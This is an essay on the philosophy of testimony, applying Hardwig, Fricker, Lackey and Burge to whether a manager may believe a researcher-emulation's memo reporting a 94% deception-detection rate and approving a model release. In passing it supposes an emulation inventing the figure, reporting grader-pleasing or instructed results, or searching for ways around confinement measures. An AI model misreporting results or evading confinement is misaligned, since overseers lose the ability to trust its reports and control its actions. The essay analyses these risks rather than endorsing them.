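# Assurance and Evidential Views of Testimony Applied to an Emulated Expert's Research Claims

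## Emulated researchers and the question of believing them

The epistemology of testimony is the philosophical study of when and why people may believe what others tell them. Its usual examples are everyday ones, such as a stranger giving directions or a friend mentioning that a shop is open. Scientists also rely on testimony, since they seldom repeat the work that their own work rests on. The philosopher John Hardwig made this dependence a subject of its own. Software that imitates particular researchers adds an odd new case, because its words may have the style, and perhaps the judgment, of a trusted expert who never said them.

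Suppose an AI company is about to release a new language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. The company also runs an emulation of a respected AI safety researcher, a system built to think or answer as that person would. The emulation produces a memo with two statements. The first is a result, "this test detects deceptive answers in 94% of new cases", where new cases are ones that nobody used in building the test. The second is an approval, "this evaluation is adequate for release".

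A manager at the company reads the memo and must decide by morning. Checking the 94% figure would take weeks, because she would have to collect new cases, establish by some other means which answers were deceptive, and rerun the test. She would also need the expertise that the company wanted the researcher for in order to check the approval. The original human researcher has not seen the memo.

### Why anyone would copy a researcher

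The idea of copying researchers comes from a worry that AI may improve faster than people learn to make it safe. One could try to slow AI down or speed up safety research. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the researcher known as davidad, the host describes a further option, which is to scan the brains of safety researchers, turn the scans into working software, and run the software faster than a living brain. The most hopeful enthusiasts imagine thousands of such copies finishing in months or years work that might otherwise take far longer.

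Nobody can scan a brain well enough to emulate it, so some enthusiasts proposed a simpler substitute after ChatGPT appeared. They would collect everything a researcher had written, from papers to social media posts, and fine-tune the best available language model on it, which means continuing the model's training on that narrower body of text. They would repeat the process whenever a better model came out. They had in mind researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they hoped for a version of the institute that people could consult at any hour.

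They imagined the emulation looking for ways around a set of confinement measures, putting a technical paper into newspaper English, criticising a research plan, or explaining what is wrong with an amateur's simple solution to the whole problem. In most of these cases the user can judge the output for herself, for example by trying a suggested way around a security measure. The manager is worse placed, because the memo gives her a number and a verdict but nothing she can test before morning.

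One respondent suggested putting the same questions to the emulation and the researcher, measuring how far their answers differ, and having the researcher rate the emulation as a substitute on several scales. This is a sensible test of likeness. The manager could learn from the scores how often the emulation answers as the researcher would, but not how often it answers correctly. The comparison also covers only questions the researcher has had time to answer, which excludes the 94% that the researcher has never looked at.

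### Two kinds of emulation

The expensive proposal would produce a brain emulation, which is a simulation of a particular person's brain in enough detail to reproduce that person's thinking. The cheap one would produce a text-trained imitation, which is a language model trained or prompted to produce what a particular person would write.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for brains. On their definition, an emulation behaves like the original system because it reproduces the processes inside that system, down to some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation behaves like the original but may work differently inside. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible,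 whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

The same thing could happen with the memo. A text-trained imitation might write "94%" without running any test, because the original tends to report figures like that. Or it might have run the test, since language models can now operate other software, and reported the result in an identical sentence.

Systems trained on text already imitate researchers. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that builds a layered memory, *M* = Build(*C*), from an author's collected papers *C*. The memory holds facts, how the author's ideas developed, and a personal style. Given a question *q*, the system uses this memory to produce an answer, *a* = Answer(*q*, *M*). The goal is a system that "answers as the scientist". Authors 39 (2026), an online platform, offers "AI researcher twins" trained on public papers. It warns users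 that the real researchers have not endorsed the twins and that the responses do not reflect those researchers' current views. Users therefore lose one simple reason to believe a twin, which is that the expert stands behind its words.

Whether such systems capture more than a writing style is an empirical question. To test it, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the papers of 217 AI researchers in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* The benchmark gives a model a researcher's earlier work and tests whether it can reason about a later topic as that researcher did.

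No brain emulation of a person exists. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Emulating a fly is some way off too. In September 2026, after the release of a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, videos circulated of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no full loop from sensation to movement. The wiring diagram leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse, and much else that a faithful simulation needs.

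Brain emulation would also be expensive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* roughly estimates that imaging one human brain within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes and $120 billion, before research and running costs. The appeal of emulation is that software derived from a human brain might offer a better guarantee of human values than a language model does. However, one participant raises the possibility of "humanish" systems, which look and behave like people but work differently inside. If the manager's memo arrived today, it would come from a text-trained imitation. Brain emulation is still a useful hypothetical because it removes the objection that the system has only learned how the original person writes.

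### A finding and a sign-off

The 94% is a finding, a claim offered as the result of research. Its truth does not depend on who makes it, and a stranger with the right data could establish it as well as the original could. "This evaluation is adequate for release" is a sign-off, a declaration made in a recognised role that work is adequate for others to act on. A sign-off contains a judgment about the work, but it also presupposes a standard of adequacy and someone with the standing to apply it, so the same sentence from a visitor to the building would not authorise a release.

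The sign-off could be a mistake even if the finding is true. If the released model gives a million deceptive answers in a year, a test that catches 94% of them misses 60,000, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers were about. The 94% figure also doesn't measure how often the test flags honest answers as deceptive. If the true rate were 91%, the finding would be false, but the evaluation might still be adequate.

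### Testimony, warrant and defeaters

Philosophers use "testimony" broadly to mean someone's saying that something is so, considered as a source of belief for others. Nick Leonard (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, collects several stricter definitions, which would classify the memo in different ways. C. A. J. Coady requires the speaker to have the relevant competence, authority or credentials. Jennifer Lackey gives separate conditions for speakers and hearers. A speaker who testifies must reasonably intend to convey the information, but for a hearer it is enough to reasonably take an act of communication as conveying it. By Lackey's condition for hearers, the memo might count as testimony for the manager even if the emulation intends nothing, so calling it testimony settles little.

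Warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold and a candidate for knowledge. (Leonard uses "warranted" and "justified" interchangeably, though some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, distinguish them.) A warranted belief can be false. For example, someone can reasonably accept a careful colleague's report even when the report turns out to be wrong.

A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the warrant a belief would otherwise have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, doubts the hearer has, from normative defeaters, doubts the hearer ought to have. If the manager remembers that the emulation cited a non-existent paper last week and now distrusts the emulation, she has a psychological defeater. If she knows of many such incidents and still does not doubt it, she has a normative one.

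### Three accounts of why a hearer may believe

On an evidential view, a person's word supports belief by indicating that what they say is true, roughly as a thermometer reading supports a belief about the temperature. Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony* describes the simplest version, in which the hearer infers the claim from her belief that the speaker's testimony indicates that the claim is true, and needs a justification for that belief too.

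This simplest version is a form of reductionism. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on someone's word. The emulation's past results could justify the manager in believing the 94% figure if she had checked enough of them herself, but not if she knew of them only from the vendor's brochure.

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, who defended this view in the eighteenth century, pointed out that children trust what people tell them before they have any experience to reason from. If this default extends to emulations, the manager might not need a track record from the emulation before believing it.

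On the assurance view, as Nickel describes it in *Assurance views of testimony*, a speaker who tells somebody something takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives the hearer a different kind of warrant from the one evidence gives. If a third party challenges the belief, the hearer can refer the challenge back to the speaker. It would therefore matter a great deal to the manager who, if anyone, had taken responsibility for the memo.

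### Being reliable and having reason to think so

The claim that warrant comes from the speaker's actual reliability is easy to confuse with the claim that the hearer must have reasons to believe the speaker is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* distinguishes between requiring the hearer to have beliefs about the speaker's reliability and requiring only that the speaker be reliable.

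In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard retells two cases from the literature that show how the claims differ. In the first, Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one highway and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. Anyone who holds that warrant depends on the speaker's actual reliability, whatever the hearer knows about it, seems committed to saying that you may believe Rebecca but not Umar. David James Barnett and others find that hard to accept because, as far as you can tell, the two are equally trustworthy.

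The other case is Sanford Goldberg's. Wilma has known Fred for years as a highly reliable speaker. For motives of his own, Fred tells her a made-up story about where Barney has been, and by luck the story is true. Wilma's reasons for trusting Fred are as good as ever, but she does not seem to know where Barney was.

Emulations could put the manager in either position. Two vendors might offer her equally fluent emulations of the same researcher, one accurate and the other careless, and she might be unable to tell which one wrote the memo. Or she might have checked her company's emulation herself and found that it had an excellent record. If an engineer then moved it to a newer language model overnight and its accuracy dropped, she would still have all the same reasons to trust it the next morning.

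Theories of testimony disagree about whether warrant depends on the hearer's reasons, the speaker's reliability, or both. Reductionists require the hearer to have reasons for believing the testimony. Testimonial reliabilists base warrant on the reliability of the processes that produce the belief, and many of them include the speaker's part in those processes. Lackey requires both a reliable speaker and a hearer with at least some positive reasons. Appealing to the speaker's responsibility does not settle whether reliability is needed, because some defenders of the assurance view, including Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran, also require the speaker to be reliable.

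In what follows, the manager knows that an emulation produced the memo, cannot check either statement before she has to decide, and so far has no defeater. What would entitle her to accept each statement, the first that the test detects deceptive answers in 94% of new cases, and the second that the evaluation is adequate for release?

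## Hardwig on knowledge that rests on other experts

On John Hardwig's view, the manager could rationally accept the memo's 94% figure without seeing any data if a human researcher had written it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) started from beliefs he held without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. He did not want to call them all irrational, so he looked for another kind of good reason to hold them.

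He called this position epistemic dependence. In a typical case, according to Rolin (2020) in *Trust in Science*, someone else has the evidence, and relying on that person is more rational than relying on oneself or spending a great deal of time understanding the evidence. The manager, who would need weeks to check the figure and has until morning, is in this position.

### Good reasons that are not evidence

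Suppose A has evidence for a claim *p* and B has none. Hardwig proposed that B can still believe *p* rationally when the following holds:

*B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.*

A is the expert and B is the layman, Hardwig's word for anyone who lacks the expertise in question. B's reasons might be that A trained in the field and spent two years studying the problem. Hardwig discussed only claims for which there is evidence, by which he meant roughly whatever counts towards establishing that a claim is true.

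Hardwig concluded that B's reasons are good, but that they are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for *p*. One argument is that the case for *p* is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. The other is that a chain of people relying on one another must end in someone who has the evidence itself, because nobody can establish a claim by finding out who believes it.

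The first argument is weaker than it looks, because B's own case for *p* improves even if the total case stays the same. The manager has no information about the test's accuracy until she hears from a competent researcher. If evidence is whatever makes a claim more likely given what one already knows, the researcher's testimony gives her some. Hardwig is right that her reasons add nothing to the researcher's data, since nobody who had studied the data would become more confident on learning that the manager trusts the researcher.

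Hardwig expected this objection and answered it in a footnote. Suppose A has evidence for *p*, another expert, C, has evidence against it, and B believes *p* only because of A. Then only A's reasons, not B's, count against C's. He also thought that B could have good reasons to believe that A had good reasons even when no evidence for *p* existed, as might happen if A were a skilled fraud. As a fallback, he argued that B's reasons depend logically on A's however philosophers define evidence, and that most of Hardwig's other conclusions require only this dependence.

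B may be poorly equipped to judge A's findings. In the worst case, B has not done the inquiry, lacks the competence to do it, and cannot assess A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that he could never obtain the evidence for relativity, however hard he tried. He could follow studies of how mass media affect voters, but he could not judge their methods. Similarly, the manager understands what 94% means but may have no idea what an adequate evaluation would have to contain.

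Hardwig thought that B's belief could be rational even with all four handicaps. A complex culture has more knowledge relevant to a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If B's belief were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, which Hardwig found paradoxical. This is a good reason to want his conclusion, but it doesn't settle how good B's reasons for relying on A have to be. Degrees and colleagues' opinions usually supply those reasons when A is a human expert, but it is less obvious what would supply them when A is an emulation.

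### When thinking for oneself is less rational

Hardwig argued that a rational layman defers to experts on most subjects. A person can choose a few subjects to master, but someone who insisted on independent judgment about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Immanuel Kant had made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error, which Hardwig considered a romantic ideal.

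A layman, B, who doubts an expert, A, can ask other experts about him. Asking another expert, C, adds a condition to the formula, because B now needs good reasons to think that C can judge whether A's reasons are good. Asking may be a sensible precaution, but it makes B dependent on C as well.

Hardwig concluded from this that a patient should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on his illness. A layman may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge them, and the layman may have to drop one that still seems good to him. On this view, the manager could ask whether the new cases were too easy, but she ought to accept a competent researcher's explanation that they were not.

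This deference has limits. When experts disagree and B cannot rank them, B should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some nonrational basis. B cannot rationally defer without a way to find out who the experts are. B may also refuse to defer because of doubts about the expert personally. The expert may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, be hiding a mistake to protect his standing, be covering for colleagues, or be giving in to pressure from his field. Hardwig observed that such suspicions matter more when a layman raises them than when a colleague does, because colleagues can test a biased expert's arguments.

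Much therefore depends on recognising an expert, and Hardwig conceded that a layman could expose only the more obvious quacks. He defined experts as people whose inquiry has been "sustained, prolonged, and systematic", not as people with true views, since it is often impossible to say whose views are true. He thought outsiders could often find out who had done such work. This was reasonable in 1985, when writing like an expert usually took years of study.

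### The charm experiment and the chain of knowers

Researchers are in the layman's position too, even within their own fields. Hardwig's main example is a physics article with 99 authors on charmed particles, which are short-lived and contain a type of quark called charm. William Bugg, a physicist on the team, explained to Hardwig how they had done the experiment.

Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five regional groups to go through more than two million photographs. They measured about 300,000 interesting events and used computers to isolate 47 charm events. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data.

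Many of the 99 authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Even a very gifted and long-lived physicist could not have usefully done the whole experiment alone, since Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years.

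Hardwig represented this kind of cooperation as a chain of five people, whom he also called A to E. The table replaces the letters he used for the claims with a version of the memo's finding produced by a human team.

| Person | Knows at first hand | Knows that someone else knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | The labels on 1,000 deceptive answers are correct (*m*) | |
| B | The answers are a fair sample of new cases (*n*) | |
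| C | If *m*, the test caught 940 of 1,000 deceptive answers (*o*) | A knows *m* |
| D | If *n* and *o*, the test detects about 94% of deceptive answers in new cases (*p*) | B knows *n*, and C knows *o* |
| E | | D knows *p* |

E could be the manager. She has no first-hand evidence for any part of the finding, and D, who announces it, has never looked at the labels. This raises the question of whether anyone knows *p*.

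Hardwig thought it absurd to say that nobody knows *p*, because much of science would then not be knowledge. He left two other options. Either D and E know *p* vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or the community of five knows *p* but no individual does. On the second option, D and E may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig thought this option might be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower has the evidence and understands it.

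### Trust in the expert's character

Hardwig returned to the subject in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), this time setting aside the communal option and defending vicarious knowledge. He argued that anyone who rejects vicarious knowledge must say that people cannot know anything in fields with too much evidence for one person, that people can know things while ignoring most of the best evidence, or that only groups know. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) examines Hardwig's paper in detail.

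Hardwig also described what a layman has to believe about an expert who tells him something. The expert must be saying what she believes. She must be in a position to know what would count as good reasons for the claim and to have them. And she must actually have good reasons when she thinks she does. An honest and skilled researcher can fail this last condition by habitually overrating her results, and a layman would have trouble noticing. He summed up a trustworthy expert as truthful, competent and conscientious.

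Character matters because colleagues cannot watch each other work. A researcher decides alone whether to rerun an analysis that came out conveniently, and her readers see only the result. Hardwig doubted that self-interest would keep researchers honest, because they may deal with each other too seldom and others may rarely detect cheating. He also doubted that the institutions of science catch enough fraud to make up for this. In his view, the scientific community therefore has "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members".

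On this account, a layman will take an expert's word as a good reason only if he trusts her, and it will be a good reason only if she is trustworthy. Wilma trusted her friend Fred, but he had invented the story he told her, so his word gave her no good reason to believe it, even though it happened to be true.

### Whether researchers need to trust each other

Blais gave a game-theoretic answer in 1987, which Miller and Freiman summarise in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. He treated truthful reporting as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Researchers can keep cooperation stable by rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones, so nobody needs to assume good character. Karen Frost-Arnold objected that some requests for information happen only once, some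 researchers never learn that a colleague misled them, and graduate students are in no position to punish anyone, yet people in these situations still extend trust.

Blais's mechanism fits an emulation badly, at least if we treat the emulation as the other player. The manager can stop consulting it, but the emulation may lose nothing as a result. The vendor would lose a customer, so the threat might still give the vendor a reason to keep the product accurate.

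Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman thought Hardwig had underestimated how much evidence hearers have. Someone who cannot assess the data may still know that several sources agree, that the speaker is sincere and competent, or that experts of this kind have often predicted correctly. Boaz Miller defended Hardwig by comparing two scientists who have exactly the same evidence about their colleagues' trustworthiness. The first scientist's colleague has sufficient evidence for his claim, while the second's makes the same claim on defective evidence. Only the first scientist gains knowledge. Since the cases differ only in the colleagues' evidence, Miller concluded that the colleague has part of what justifies the first scientist's belief.

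The comparison shows that whether B knows something can depend on evidence that only A has. It shows less clearly that B's justification depends on that evidence too, since both scientists could be equally justified and the second unlucky. Similarly, the manager might be equally reasonable in believing an emulation that ran the test or one that made up an identical sentence, but she could not learn the test's accuracy from the made-up one.

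Kappel thinks Hardwig defended the wrong principle. In 1991 Hardwig argued at length that if B knows that A knows *p*, then B knows *p*. But nobody can know something false, so if A knows *p*, then *p* is true. If B knows that A knows *p* and can draw this inference, B knows *p*. Almost any philosopher would accept this, and it doesn't depend on trust. The case is difficult when B is in no position to know whether A has good evidence, which Kappel thinks is common in science.

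For that case he proposes treating trust as a disposition to accept what a source reports on some subject, without basing this on a belief that the source is trustworthy. Such trust can give B knowledge or justified belief if the source is trustworthy and B's trust is discriminating and sensitive to defeaters. Trust is discriminating if it tends to be placed in trustworthy sources, and a social system can select those sources for B. If the company let staff consult only emulations that had passed strict checks, the manager's trust might be discriminating even if she knew nothing about the checks.

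Kappel's proposal depends on a reliabilist view of justification, so anyone who thinks the manager needs reasons of her own will reject it. Kappel also describes people who, because they trust a source, hold a belief more confidently than their own evidence warrants. An emulation that writes exactly like a respected researcher could easily have this effect on the manager. Her extra confidence would be justified only if trusting such systems were a reliable way to form beliefs.

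Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, want the layman to have reasons he can give to others. They complain that Hardwig never explained how trust in an expert could supply such reasons, since trustworthiness is a fact about the expert that the layman may be unable to check. They propose instead that the layman gains a justification when he raises doubts and the expert answers them. Suppose a patient who feels healthy is told he has a severe disease and asks the doctor why she thinks so. She explains that nothing else would plausibly account for his blood test readings. The patient still cannot interpret the readings, but the doctor's answer gives him a reason to regard her as an expert and to believe the diagnosis.

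This describes many good conversations with doctors reasonably well, but it works much less well for an emulation. A person who can answer a wide range of doubts about a field has usually studied it, so good answers are some sign of expertise. A language model can answer the manager's doubts fluently whether or not anyone ran the test. Leefmann and Lesle also rely on the expert's interest in keeping her reputation as a good informant, and an emulation may have no such interest. The manager should still ask, because a bad answer would be informative, though a satisfying one would give her little evidence about the 94%.

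Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists have to trust each other. He defines trusting a colleague's report as being disposed to think and act on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for it. Relying on a colleague means assuming only that she can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. For example, Ty Cobb's career batting average, still the record by Machery's account, was .366, so even he failed nearly two times in three. Nobody should have trusted him to get a hit on a given attempt, but any team would have relied on him to try.

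Machery raises a practical worry about what happens when trust turns out to be unjustified. He quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral researcher's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that the postdoc had made data up. The senior scientist can stay in science without trusting blindly again, by relying on her colleagues when she has real indications of their competence and intentions.

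But a person who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. Machery's lost hiker can follow uncertain directions because he can ask the next person he meets. Similarly, a scientist can often wait for another laboratory's result. The manager has to decide on a release by morning, and "the test might detect 94% of deceptive answers" is a weak basis for that decision. She might reasonably use the figure for a small trial that the company could stop at any time.

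### The emulation in the expert's place

Hardwig's formula becomes demanding when the expert is the emulation, because the manager must have good reasons to believe that the emulation has good reasons to believe the 94% figure. Hardwig explained that a layman could meet this condition with a human expert by having good reasons to think the expert has conducted the necessary inquiry.

Establishing the finding requires running a particular test on particular cases. A brain emulation might remember the original's twenty years of research without having run this test, while a text-trained imitation with access to other software might have run it that afternoon. The more faithful copy could therefore be the worse source for this figure, although the original's knowledge would help the emulation choose a good test and notice when something had gone wrong.

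It is harder to say whether the imitation "has" the reasons. In a weak sense, it has them if the results determined what it wrote, so that it would have written 88% if the test had caught 88%. Hardwig's knowers also understand the evidence and see how it supports the claim. Some philosophers will doubt that a language model understands anything, whereas a successful brain emulation would presumably understand whatever the original person did. The manager can avoid part of this dispute if the emulation kept proper records, because an engineer who read them would have the evidence. The chain would then end in a person, regardless of what the emulation understood.

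The emulation's place in the chain matters too. Suppose it takes D's place, and people checked the labels, drew the sample and ran the test. Those people have the evidence, and the emulation contributes only the last inference. But if the emulation wrote "94%" because the original's papers often contain such figures, the manager's chain leads back to the original, who had evidence about other tests. The memo's figure then doesn't depend on the work of A, B and C, however well they did it. If copies of the emulation fill every place from A to D, as the enthusiasts' thousands of fast researchers might, no human has any of the evidence.

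Hardwig's communal option does not clearly help with this last case. Computers also processed the charm data, but physicists worked on every stage. Miller and Freiman ask whether an instrument's output can be part of a community's knowledge directly or whether a human researcher must report it first. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied physicists at the CERN laboratory, treated people and equipment as one thing that others could trust. Ronald Giere replied that such a collective lacks consciousness and intentions, so it is not a genuine knower. If copies did all the work and Giere's objection applies to them as well, the manager would be relying on a community with no knowers in it.

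A sign-off raises a further difficulty because it depends partly on how bad different mistakes would be. Torsten Wilholt argued that trusting a researcher includes assuming that she weighs the consequences of errors roughly as one would oneself. Judging a model "adequate for release" requires weighing the consequences of approving a deceptive model against those of delaying a harmless one. The manager would therefore need reasons to think that the emulation had the relevant evidence and weighed these consequences acceptably. The original's published papers might provide very little evidence about how it weighed them.

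Most of Hardwig's personal objections still make sense when the expert is an emulation, though some change their target:

- **Interest in the outcome.** The company wants to release the model, and it also runs the emulation. The manager can ask who chose the emulation's training material and whether anyone adjusted it after it refused to approve something.
- **Covering for colleagues.** If the emulation is built on a relative of the model under evaluation, the two may share blind spots. The effect could resemble one colleague covering for another without anyone intending it.
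- **Giving in to pressure.** A human expert may fear disapproval from her field, whereas training may have pushed the emulation towards answers that graders like.
- **Lying.** A speaker who lies says something she does not believe, so this charge makes sense only if the emulation has beliefs. The manager can still ask whether an employee instructed it to report a good result.

The original researcher's good character does not settle these questions, because the researcher has no control over what a company does to a copy. The manager could follow Hardwig's advice and ask another expert, but she should not count a second copy of the same emulation as another expert, since it would probably share the first copy's faults.

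### Why both sides can claim Hardwig

In *Confiança nos outros e diálogo*, Silva Filho discusses Hardwig and sets out Benjamin McMyler's three models of how a hearer may depend on a speaker. McMyler's evidential model corresponds to the evidential view, and his second-person model corresponds to the assurance view. In his third model, the inheritance model, the hearer takes over the justification that the speaker already has. Hardwig's papers contain material that fits each model.

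Hardwig's formula requires B to have good reasons to think that A is competent and has done the work, and an evidential theorist can point out that these look like ordinary evidence of reliability. Hardwig denied that they are evidence for *p*, but his fallback allows an evidential theorist to call them evidence and keep nearly everything else in his account. An evidential theorist can also accept his emphasis on character, since honest and careful people make fewer false reports when nobody is watching.

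An assurance theorist can point to the same denial. If the layman's good reason to believe *p* is not evidence for *p*, the speaker's assumption of responsibility might provide that reason. The 1991 paper goes further in this direction by making knowledge depend on trust between people. The suspicions Hardwig allows a layman to raise, such as bad faith, are also ones people normally raise about a person and not an instrument.

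Hardwig's formula does not fully support either the assurance view or the evidential view. It does not require A to tell B anything. B could satisfy it by reading A's private notebook and learning of A's qualifications from someone else, although A would have given B no assurance. The inheritance view may fit vicarious knowledge better than either rival, because vicarious knowledge depends on A having the evidence. With human experts, the difference between having the evidence and giving assurance seldom matters in practice, since the researcher who did the work usually also answers for the result. But an emulation could run the test correctly and report it accurately without anyone taking responsibility for the 94% figure.

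## The evidential view and the speaker's reliability

If an emulation runs the test correctly and reports the result accurately, an evidential theorist doesn't think anyone has to take responsibility for it as well. The memo supports the 94% figure to the extent that the emulation would be unlikely to report that figure if it were wrong. A thermometer has no intentions and can't take responsibility for its readings, yet people reasonably believe the readings if the thermometer has a good record.

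The view easily explains why people believe some speakers and not others. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a passer-by stating a sophisticated mathematical proposition. You would have much more reason to accept it from a mathematics professor you know than from a nine-year-old. He also imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded, you lose whatever right you had to believe him. The manager would likewise lose her right to believe the emulation if she learned that it had no access to the test results when it wrote "94%".

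### Hume and testimony in general

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that our confidence in testimony comes only from observing that people's reports usually match the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the inference this suggests: someone tells me *p*; this person, or similar people, have generally been right about things like *p*; so *p* is probably true.

A lot depends on who counts as "like this person". The manager could group the emulation with AI safety researchers, language models, or earlier versions of itself, and she would get a different track record each time.

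Global reductionists base the hearer's justification on the reliability of testimony in general, which the hearer must establish without relying on testimony. C. A. J. Coady objected that no normal person could do this, and Dewhu (2010), in *Take My Word for It*, agrees. Someone who checks a friend's date of birth against a birth certificate is still relying on a registrar's testimony. Goldman is a little more hopeful about children. A small child who hears people talk about the furry cat can see both the cat and the speaker looking at it, so the child may get good early evidence that people talk about what they know.

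The manager did not grow up checking what emulations say against what she could observe. Even if she could show that human testimony is generally reliable, she would learn little about a new kind of source making a surprising claim.

### Fricker on this speaker and this claim

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, also thinks global reduction looks hopeless, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting people. But on her local reductionism, the hearer needs only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this particular utterance, and that evidence must not already assume the speaker is trustworthy.

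As a first approximation, Fricker defines a trustworthy speaker with a conditional:

*If S were to assert that P on this occasion, then P would be true.*

Fricker rejects the simpler condition "either S does not assert P, or P is true", because it holds whenever P is true, whatever the speaker is like. An emulation that picked 94% at random would meet it if the figure happened to be right. She wants the condition to be a property of the speaker, which the hearer can usually establish only by knowing something about their character or circumstances.

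This definition does not mention intentions, so an emulation could satisfy it. Fricker's fuller account is harder for an emulation to satisfy because it divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. On this account, as DuVall (2026) explains in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she said. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, confused, or right. The hearer should believe her only if, on the best explanation, she is both sincere and competent.

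The manager can also look for the best explanation of the memo. The emulation may have run the test and reported the result, or it may have imitated the original's papers or followed an employee's instructions. Only the first explanation supports the finding. The manager might be able to check it against the emulation's records, whereas a human colleague keeps no comparable record of why she wrote a sentence.

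The concept of sincerity is harder to apply to a system that may have no beliefs. But sincerity matters to an evidential theorist only because it links what a competent speaker says to what she has found out. If something else links the emulation's words to the test results, sincerity seems unnecessary.

Dewhu objects that the evidence Fricker describes cannot justify accepting each statement, so her account still relies on a general habit of acceptance. This is a fair worry about conversations with strangers, where people usually have little evidence about the speaker. It is less serious for the manager, who could have an engineer inspect the records or ask the emulation the same question a hundred times.

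### Reliable statements without reliable beliefs

Jennifer Lackey's view of testimony fits emulations better than Fricker's. Lackey argues that a hearer needs the speaker's statement to be reliable, but not the speaker's beliefs. In her best-known example, a devout creationist teaches her pupils evolutionary theory, which she doesn't believe, because she considers it her duty to present what the evidence supports. The pupils still seem to learn from her that humans evolved, because her statements follow the scientific evidence.

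On this view, a text-trained imitation with no beliefs could be a good source if its statements were reliable. A brain emulation could also be a bad source despite having the original's well-founded beliefs. Suppose the company runs every memo through a program that makes it sound more confident before anyone reads it. The emulation might believe that the test catches between 80% and 95% of deceptive answers, but the manager would read "94%".

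Lackey requires the hearer to have positive reasons, but reliabilists such as Goldman do not. Graham (2016) points out in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* that a reliabilist of Goldman's kind leaves it to science to discover which processes are reliable. Such a reliabilist could not tell by reflection alone whether staff who simply believe emulations have justified beliefs, because that would depend on how often the emulations were right.

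### Whether the default right to believe covers emulations

Coady defended the default right to believe speakers by arguing that a language could not exist unless most statements people made in it were true. According to Dewhu, Peter Graham replied that even if testimony is necessarily reliable in this way, that does not justify a hearer in accepting it. The argument seems even weaker for emulations, because English already exists and would survive if every statement by an emulation were false.

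Tyler Burge's defence is more promising. His Acceptance Principle allows a person to accept something presented to her as true if she understands it, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* divides his argument into three claims: speech and writing indicate propositional thought (thought that something is so), propositional thought indicates a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

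Graham observes that this argument would apply equally to a human, a Martian or "an intelligent blob", so it would probably apply to a successful brain emulation too. Burge's opening claim is hard to apply to a text-trained imitation, which can write intelligible sentences because it was trained on what rational people wrote. Its fluency shows that there were rational sources in its history, but not that any of them is the source of the 94% figure.

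Burge also has to explain why rational speakers would not lie when it suited them. He answers that one function of reason is to present truth regardless of anyone's special interests, so a liar goes against part of her own rationality. Graham doubts that this makes rational speakers reliable. For example, a rabbit's danger detector may raise more false alarms than true ones and still serve its function, since a rabbit loses little by running when there is no danger. Similarly, the company may have built the emulation to report true findings, but that doesn't show that most of its reports are true.

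On Graham's account of Burge, a hearer is entitled to believe what people say only if doing so is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions in which people acquired the ability to understand one another. The entitlement can survive in abnormal conditions as long as the hearer has no reason to think she is in them. Someone who mistook the memo for a human colleague's work might therefore be entitled to believe it. But the manager knows that an emulation wrote it, and people did not learn to understand language by talking to emulations, so her knowledge could remove the entitlement.

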